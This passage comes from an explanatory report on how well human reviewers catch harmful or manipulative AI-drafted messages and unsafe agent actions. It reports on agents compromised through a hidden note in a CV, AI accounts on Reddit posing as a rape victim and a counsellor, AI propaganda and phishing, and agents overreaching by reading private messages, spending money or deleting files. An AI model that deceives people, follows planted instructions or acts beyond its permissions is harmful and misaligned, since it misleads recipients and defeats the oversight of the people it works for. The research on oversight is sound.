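People also seem to overestimate their ability to spot deception. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people who worked with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. One agent ranked job applicants after reading a hidden note in a CV, and another inflated the price of a travel option to push a rival company. Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident they could spot problems with AI. In the condition with only a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time, and only 2.7% correctly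 identified the deception.

The noticing rate rose to 20.0% with a constant on-screen reminder and to 25.0% with alerts that interrupted the work. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others in all three conditions. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the output while trusting the process that produced it. An experienced reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a well-written draft. But some of the attacks left little trace in what participants saw, so the low rates partly reflect missing information rather than careless reading.

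A reviewer's situation falls between those in these experiments. Like the participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, reviewers know they are supposed to check the text, but they are usually looking for mistakes and have no neutral version to compare it with. Their recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to well over half.

### Can people stop manipulation without recognising it?

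A reviewer can stop a manipulative tactic without being able to name it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how people supervise an AI agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data.

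Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. They didn't know the study was about dark patterns.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their detailed results are less impressive. Avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two, so the figure of 14 counts the ties as improvements. The results for seven of the patterns show how much they varied:

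| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| False urgency | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shaming | 100.0% | 100.0% |

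Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person can change it by nine points. The large gains on default settings and confusing questions are still encouraging. Participants often achieved them without identifying the trick, by stopping as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

This caution came with less attention to manipulation. When supervising, participants said they had noticed no dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulative claims about the others. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent was doing something, which left them less attention for the website. Someone reviewing a draft could likewise focus on whether it answers the question and overlook how it could manipulate the recipient.

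Much of the avoidance may also be due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five, which are the first five in the table. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, those five are the best guide to what the supervisors contributed. Supervisors avoided them between 25% and 82% of the time. A model that has written a manipulative draft may not pause to warn its reviewer.

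Stopping at the first odd sign is also harder in pre-send review. The participants knew what they wanted from each website and could skip a task without consequence, but Priya has to answer the customer, and nothing in the retention reply looks odd. Everyone in the study resisted false urgency and shaming, but they were the targets themselves and were using fictional personal details, so they might not have removed the same pressure from a message to someone else.

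### Does removing the tactics protect the recipient?

Deleting manipulative sentences may not reduce a message's influence by much. Shen and colleagues measured how far 1,035 people changed their beliefs after talking to a chatbot, which had a hidden aim in most of the groups. When they scored the conversations with four existing methods of detecting manipulation and persuasion, the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. So a reviewer who removes three tactics from a draft may not prevent more harm than one who removes a single tactic. Removing tactics would still reduce process harm, because the message would treat the recipient with more respect.

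Knowing the aim behind a message may help more. In Smith and colleagues' main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. Some participants saw labels that named the chatbot's tactics and explained its possible aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without labels.

The labels were accurate because the chatbot had to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the software displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues took this approach because they could not label the text reliably. The experiment therefore shows how useful this information could be, but it does not show that a reviewer can work it out by reading the draft.

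### What would a direct test measure?

No published trial appears to have measured how much manipulation drafts contained before review and how much remained in the messages sent. Experiments on chatbots and websites suggest that reviewers could miss a lot of it, but we can't tell from them what share reviewers would catch.

Such a trial would probably need to plant manipulative sentences in drafts, because it would be hard to find enough natural ones. In *AI Watchdog*, each trained coder confirmed 45 of the 51 scripted tactics in the sample (88%) and flagged two of the 99 neutral replies (2%). If 10 of 1,000 ordinary drafts were manipulative, equally accurate coders would find about nine of them but also flag about 20 honest drafts. More than two thirds of the flagged drafts would be false alarms, and any catch rate based on the coders' labels would be close to meaningless.

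Researchers could test whether reviewers recognise manipulation by writing two versions of each draft that differ by one sentence. For example, one version might mention a real deadline and the other an invented one. Reviewers would receive one version at random, along with the customer's records, and would not know the purpose of the study. If they removed the invented deadline from 40% of drafts and the real one from 30%, most removals of the invented deadline would be routine trimming. The trial should report results separately for guilt, false urgency and invented experience, because reviewers can check some of these against records and not others. It should also include series of messages that are manipulative only when read together.

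Another group of staff would need to write replies without drafts, since people can also pressure customers without a model's help. Judges who didn't know the source of each message could then assess them all for manipulation, including any manipulation that reviewers had added. To measure outcome harm, researchers could ask volunteers playing the customer to read the messages and decide whether to cancel. They could compare these decisions with those of volunteers who had read only the plain facts.

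## What does review do when the sender wants to persuade or deceive?

Reviewers remove what they don't want to send. In a clinic, that is mostly what would harm the patient, because a doctor gains nothing by giving the wrong dose. A propagandist who reviews drafts will discard the ones that miss the point or sound unconvincing. Those may be the drafts least likely to mislead anyone, so review can make the published messages more harmful on average.

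How often review catches harmful or manipulative content depends on what the reviewer wants as well as how carefully they read. Manipulation is hard to recognise in a draft, and a reviewer who does recognise it can still approve it because it serves their purpose. The best-documented example concerns deception, not clinical or factual error.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and members didn't know that these replies were written by AI.

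The team's anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. The first used only the text of the original post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the summary, a researcher reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published".

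*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), written by the forum's moderators, lists some of the published comments. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a comment that supported an argument about immigration with a story about an invented Hispanic wife and how her relatives had immigrated.

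Counts of the comments differ. The moderators put the total at about 1,700, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783, and the archive the moderators later released contains 1,532.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed that archive in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that the accounts claimed a personal identity, such as lawyer or immigrant, in 42.9% of comments and appealed to experience in 64.7%. The percentages are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and the researchers concentrated their human checks on a different set of labels. But first-person stories were clearly routine, and they were false because a model has no past to draw on.

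### Why did the reviewers let the false identities through?

The reviewers can't have overlooked the invented personas. A customer support worker may have to look up whether a deadline is real, but these reviewers already knew that no person had lived the lives in the comments. The planned instructions to the model, which Willison quotes, prohibited lying about "facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". A reviewer who followed the same rule would approve a comment in which the model claimed to be a rape survivor, even though they would reject one for an invented crime statistic.

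Under the researchers' plan, reviewers also had to delete comments that were ethically problematic or that mentioned being AI-generated, according to a passage Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*. The second requirement meant removing comments that would have revealed what the experiment was hiding from members.

The researchers defended themselves by arguing that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). This standard covers the position a comment takes but not how it persuades. The researchers also believed that the experiment would work only if members were unaware of the AI, so counting that deception as harm would have meant stopping their own study.

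The review may have failed even by this narrower standard. The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A reviewer may have missed the comment, or thought any position was acceptable in a debating forum, but approving such a comment is hard to reconcile with the researchers' defence.

It is also unclear whether all of this was pre-send review. The researchers told Reddit users that a team member had checked each comment before it appeared, but their plan allowed the check "before or shortly after" publication. The summary's six-step outline shows no review step between ranking the drafts and posting the top one. The team has not published how many comments its reviewers rejected, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate.

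### Did the false stories make the comments more persuasive?

Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, those based only on the post 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The AI rates come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team had replied to, because the researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted. Munger, who runs online field experiments himself, points out that people whose minds had changed may have been less likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the rates. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of about 8%.

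Willison raises the separate problem that the AI could invent whatever biography suited its argument, while an honest member had to rely on their own life. The experiment may partly show that fabricated stories persuade people, whoever writes them. If so, the fabrications that the reviewers approved helped make the comments persuasive.

The setting also matters, because people on this forum ask to have their minds changed. The covert chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argued with people who had not asked for a debate, and it barely changed their views.

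### The dispute and its outcome

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. Earlier experiments had often used paid participants who knew they were in a study, and the researchers argued that such experiments could not show how people respond to hidden persuasion by malicious actors. They also called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible in a forum that averaged 7,000.

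The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They noted that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on its members. They also objected that the researchers, whom the university's ethics committee had authorised to use values-based arguments, had switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. After complaining to the university, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April.

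Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands.

The university's first response was milder. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the ethics committee had advised the researchers in April 2024 to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers later issued a "full and deeply felt apology", quoted in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, and decided not to publish the results.

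In Horizons' interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst disagreed that the risks were low. Hurst said that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, but admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it. The people checking the comments, however, could see it in the text.

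It is uncertain how much the experiment harmed members. One moderator told Ho that it had left him feeling violated, but nobody measured whether the comments left readers with false beliefs or distress. The main argument that the comments were wrong is that the accounts deceived people about whom they were talking to, which is a harm whether or not anyone changed their mind.

### Does human selection make propaganda weaker?

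The Zurich team posted only comments it was willing to publish, so its results can't show what human review added. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, made a more useful comparison. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three on each topic. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 American adults about the articles' main claims. One was that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria to justify an air strike.

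The researchers also imitated a propagandist's review. Someone read all 18 AI articles and removed the two that didn't make the intended claim.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| All the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles left after review | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
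| Edited prompt, best article on each topic | 52.7% |

Review raised agreement by about two percentage points. This small gain is unsurprising, since articles that omit a claim are unlikely to persuade people of it. But several of the claims were false or debatable, so the review probably left more readers misled. Someone checking the same 18 articles for accuracy might have kept the two rejected articles and removed some of the most persuasive ones.

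The 52.7% figure is less realistic because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best article on each topic, and a propagandist would not have those results when choosing what to publish. Picking the highest of three scores also favours articles that did well by luck. The figure is better treated as a rough upper limit on what selection could have achieved with these articles.

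In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent people phishing emails, which try to trick recipients into clicking a link. AI produced some of the emails without help, and a person could correct others before they were sent. Recipients clicked the link in 54% of the fully automated emails and 56% of those with human involvement. Human experts' emails also achieved 54%, compared with 12% for a control group. The person's job was to improve the email, so there was no reason to expect fewer clicks. A hospital could use the same term, "human in the loop", for a check that protects the recipient.

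Both experiments used models that are now old. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real operation, a Russian-linked website called DC Weekly that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied other sites' articles. It then began using AI to rewrite them, and its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period before the change. In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles on the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

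A few of the published articles still contained notes from the model to its operators. In one, the model explained that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, as instructed. Anyone who read the articles before publication should have removed these notes. The site's operators may have checked some articles, but they evidently published others with little or no reading. Wack and colleagues did not compare reviewed articles with unreviewed ones, so their survey can't show whether more careful review would have made the propaganda more persuasive.

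More recently, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in conversation in a series of experiments with 6,923 people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* reports that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had done research and stood to win £1,000. Nobody reviewed the AI's messages. An organisation that wants to persuade people may now gain little from having a person improve each message, which weakens one of its reasons for keeping a reviewer.

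### Could review still hold a deceptive sender back?

Even a reviewer who shares the sender's aims takes time, which could limit how many people the sender reaches when the volume is high. The median comment in the Zurich archive was 226 words long, so reading 15 a day at 240 words a minute would take about a quarter of an hour. Review was no obstacle to an experiment of that size. An operation that matched the forum's 7,000 daily posts with comments of the same length, and had to read them all, would need about 110 hours of reading a day, or 14 people working full time.

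Hackenburg and colleagues give another reason to think delay matters. After coaching, the human experts could match the AI's persuasiveness when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. In a live chat, reviewing each reply before it's sent would also slow the AI down. But the researchers imposed both limits together, and a reviewer wouldn't necessarily shorten the replies, so the benefit of delay alone is unknown.

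These limits only work if the sender has to keep the reviewer. If review adds as little as it did to the phishing emails, a sender who wants volume will drop it, and DC Weekly's leftover notes suggest that its operators had already cut back on checking. Reddit restricted the Zurich experiment more than review did. Within two weeks, it had hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers tried to launch.

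Review also means that someone in the organisation knows what it is sending and could refuse to approve it or tell someone outside, whereas fully automated deception can run without anyone reading the messages. This is a serious argument for keeping people involved, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody on the Zurich team appears to have objected publicly while the experiment was running, and the forum learned of it from the researchers' own planned disclosure. But a project that a reviewer stops at the start never becomes a scandal, so known incidents will make refusal look rarer than it is. Goldstein's and Heiding's experiments don't show how often reviewers would refuse, because the people who selected and edited the text were taking part in research and had no reason to refuse.

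There is slightly better evidence that review makes senders accountable. Because the Zurich researchers said they had read every comment, they could not plausibly blame the model for the false identities. Willison and Munger both used that statement against them by quoting a comment that had passed review. The principal investigator received a warning, and the team gave up publication.

But it was difficult to establish who was responsible, even though the experiment's organisers had come forward voluntarily. The researchers' names stayed out of the press, and one of them said the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September and only started the study afterwards. Zurich's data protection commissioner didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals.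 DC Weekly published under the names of fictional journalists, so its readers had no real person to hold to account.

The researchers also used the review to reassure people. When they first wrote to the moderators, they mentioned manual checks in the same passage where they admitted hiding their use of AI. Saying that a person has read every message means little without also explaining what that person was supposed to remove.

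### What about staff paid to sell or retain?

Most commercial messages fall somewhere between a doctor's reply and covert propaganda. Priya, the customer support worker in the invented cancellation example, doesn't want to deceive anyone. If her employer started paying her a bonus for every customer who stayed, she would still have good reason to correct a wrong price, which could lead to a complaint, and to remove anything rude. But she would also have a reason to keep the sentence about the disappointed coach, because it might earn her money.

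A bonus could therefore lower her catch rate for manipulation without affecting her catch rate for errors. It could also lead her to add pressure to drafts that had none. The formula for harmful messages already includes this as *a*, but here the damage would be deliberate. Suppose 10% of drafts are manipulative, Priya fixes 20% of those, and she adds manipulation to 5% of the rest. The share of manipulative messages sent is then:

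0.10 × (1 − 0.20) + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125

In this invented example, review would have raised the figure from 10% to 12.5%. A reviewer can thus remove some manipulation and still leave customers worse off.

None of these studies tested reviewers who were paid by results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A fundraiser paid by results would have a strong incentive to approve that AI's messages with few changes. That might be harmless, because the researchers attribute the AI's advantage in persuasion to how much information it supplied and how quickly. Approving an effective draft is a problem only if the draft works by deceiving or pressuring people.

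Priya also has reasons to resist the incentive. She may sympathise with the customer, dislike putting her name to a lie, or expect to deal with the angry reply. The Zurich reviewers designed the deception and needed it for their results, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary employee would behave.

An employer could test whether pay affects what reviewers let through by randomly assigning some reviewers a bonus for retaining customers and others a fixed wage, then giving both groups the same drafts with planted errors and manipulative sentences. If the bonus group corrected just as many wrong prices but left in more appeals to guilt and false urgency, the bonus would be the likely reason.

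## When does approval become a rubber stamp?

A reviewer with nothing to gain from a harmful draft can still rubber-stamp it, approving it as they would have approved anything else. Reviewers can start doing this gradually, because each reason to check a little less may be sensible at the time. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people searched images for rare objects or approved the actions of AI agents. A few of those actions were messages or posts, but none of the studies tested whether reviewers stop looking for manipulation in drafts.

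### How does trust reduce checking?

A reviewer who has read 200 good drafts has reason to expect the next one to be good, but checking it takes as long as checking a bad one. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds and catches every harmful draft. If one draft in ten is harmful, the reviewer spends five minutes checking for each harmful draft caught. If one in a hundred is harmful, it takes 50 minutes. Preventing the harm may well be worth that time, but the reviewer notices the time spent every day and may never learn how a harmful message that got through affected its recipient.

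Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system too little because it seems reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey examined it together with automation bias, which is closely related, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This fits a clinician who reviews drafts between appointments better than someone hired only to check them.

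A reviewer who overestimates the reliability of drafts can miss errors even without being tired or bored. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI-written briefs containing figures from company accounts and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. When the researchers gave it the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common. When they told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, when in fact 30% did, it let errors through in 22.5% of cases, against none in the comparison condition. People may respond differently, but a human reviewer could easily hold a similarly outdated belief, for instance after an organisation starts using a reliable drafting tool for a new and harder kind of message.

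### Why are rare faults easy to miss?

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training does not make people immune, and researchers have found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

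One explanation is that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start to give that answer before they have finished looking. A reviewer who has approved dozens of sound drafts could develop the same habit.

Reviewers may also miss a rare kind of fault even when faults overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the difference could arise because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, a problem reviewers would share. Correcting wrong prices every day may not help a customer support worker notice a manipulative sentence that turns up twice a year.

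A second reviewer might not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who labelled images to train AI systems. Combining several people's answers generally reduced errors, but the prevalence effect remained because rarity had biased everyone in a similar way.

These results come mainly from visual search, such as looking for a knife in a suitcase. To spot a harmful draft, a reviewer has to understand it and often compare it with a record, which could make rare faults even harder to find. But reviewers of messages also have to read at least some of the text for other parts of their job, such as personalising the greeting, so they may stay more alert than someone who only answers yes or no.

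### What do volume, time pressure and habit add?

People who approve many items tend to say that they don't read them all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. The agents ask for permission before steps such as changing a file or running a command. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about these requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

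The survey relied on self-reports, so respondents were probably less careful than they said. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they looked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This approach is sensible when dangerous requests are easy to recognize, but it works badly for a friendly, routine-looking draft with one harmful sentence.

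Time pressure matters because careful review is slow. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description of each action took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide. Those who also had the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps took 38.6 seconds. This second group approved far fewer unsafe requests but rated the work as much more demanding (44.3 against 27.3 on a 100-point scale). At those speeds, 100 decisions take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full evidence. A manager who allows half an hour for 100 approvals therefore leaves too little time for the more careful review, even if the written policy requires it.

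Clinicians who answer up to 20 patient messages a day face less of this problem than support workers with long queues. But they may be just as short of time, because they fit the messages around their appointments.

People can also turn habitual approval into a setting. Anthropic, an AI company, sells a programming agent called Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of its command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks. Someone who approves a whole class of actions in advance approves each one without considering it individually. That is harmless for a command that only lists files, but much riskier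 for one that can run any program.

Software could make rubber-stamping worse by learning from it. If a reviewer approves 50 similar drafts, a developer might take this as a stable preference and stop asking for approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may instead reflect fatigue.

Reports of real accidents show the same causes, though not how common they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision, and a few reports involved both problems. People post about agents when something has gone wrong,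 so the collection leaves out the times when a user read the prompt and stopped the agent.

### What if the screen leaves out what matters?

Paying attention doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a permission prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. If the script deleted the user's photographs, rereading the prompt would not reveal it.

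In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only the short description answered 57.1% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 76.7% for people who had the full log. Another group saw the exact details of the action, such as the recipient and the file name, but not the user's instructions or the earlier steps. They still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, roughly midway between the rates for the short-description and full-log groups.

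A reviewer can read every word the recipient will get and still may not have enough information to judge the message. If Priya has no access to the price list, for instance, she will approve the retention reply whether its midnight deadline is real or invented. Her approval is a rubber stamp for that fault even if she reads the whole message attentively, and telling her to concentrate harder would not help.

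### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest direct test of routine approval in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task with Claude Code in a test environment. Claude Code asked for permission as it worked. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

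Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could happen, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its own classifier, called auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. From these figures it is possible to reconstruct all four outcomes:

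| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone. A human check is most valuable when people catch what the classifier misses, but the testers caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

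The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but part of the fall could have another cause. Anthropic does not state whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

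Anthropic's usage data show a similar contrast. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. What users are asked to approve evidently affects whether they push back. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user has a view on, while a single command can be cryptic and usually seems unimportant.

In both respects, a draft message is more like a plan. A physician knows what they want to tell a patient, and clinicians in the early deployments discarded most drafts. But people may reject a plan or a draft because it isn't what they wanted, rather than because they checked it for danger. The 39% shows that they were paying attention, though possibly not to safety.

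### How far can the 13.6% be trusted?

The result comes from a large sample, so chance could move it by only about two percentage points either way, but it is unclear what the result represents.

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing by approving the command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the testers may have recognised the command as dangerous and assumed, correctly, that it could do no harm there. A physician who signs a reply to a real patient can't assume that a mistake would be harmless.

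The study was also about commands, which take technical knowledge to judge, while most people can tell that an email is rude. The physicians in Biro's study were checking messages and caught about a third of the planted errors, but faulty drafts were far more common there.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making its own classifier the default. It designed both the test and the product, and the test used commands of the kind the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a less favorable result, with the classifier missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the same article, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

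Evidence from real use agrees with the test but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work. Another AI model, not a person, graded the harm.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people would stop a harmful message, though the low catch rate remains plausible. The finding most likely to carry over is that people in the middle of other work can approve an obviously dangerous item when it appears where they expect a routine one.

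### What does a 97% approval rate prove?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably safe. The rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. If 1% of items are harmful, a perfect reviewer who stops exactly those will approve 99%, more than Claude Code's users do.

The approval rate depends on the base rate *p*, the catch rate *c* and the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects, *f*:

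approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

Many combinations of *c* and *f* give the same answer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 items are harmful and three reviewers each reject 30:

| Invented reviewer | Harmful items stopped | Sound items rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops every harmful item, and is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Stops half of them | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Rejects items only for matters of taste | 0 | 30 | 97% |

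An approval rate becomes informative once you know what share of the drafts are harmful. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are harmful and a reviewer approves 97% of the total, the reviewer can have stopped at most 30 of the harmful ones, or 30%. In general, the catch rate can't exceed the share of drafts rejected divided by the share that are harmful. A hospital that knows from expert review that 7% of its drafts are dangerous should worry if its staff send 99% of them unedited. For a company that doesn't know how many of its drafts are harmful, the same 99% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that reviewers aren't checking them.

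Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its earlier article and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

### Why did people in another study catch more?

Human approval looked much better in an experiment published the same month. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, such as managing email, booking travel and posting online. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to read private messages, buy a $25 airport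 lounge pass and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Some participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions, let some through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How participants gave permission | People | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts |
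|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Approving each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules did, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger without them, at 25.0 points.

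The rules did badly mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted to approve or reject most overreach, and they approved 133 of those 199 prompts (67%). Participants who were asked about every action let through only 40% of the same seven actions. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt safe enough to approve more, but the experiment can't show this, because only participants who had chosen "ask" saw the prompts. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

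A person who approved each action thus blocked about 60% of the overreach in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. The settings differed in ways that could easily produce such a gap:

- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so a bad request was never a surprise. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.
- Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount, the data or the recipient. The testers had to interpret a command.
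- Supervision was the only task in the simulated day, and the average participant spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions. The testers were trying to finish a piece of software.
- Before they began, Yan's participants answered questions about when an assistant should spend, publish, delete or read private data, which may have put them on their guard.

The actions counted as failures also differed. Of the 34 participants who reviewed each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts this as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but many participants probably thought it was useful. They were much stricter about the public post, the overreach closest to pre-send review, which 27 of the 34 (79%) stopped. That is encouraging for messages whose danger is plain from a short description, but a manipulative sentence in an otherwise helpful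 email is far less obvious.

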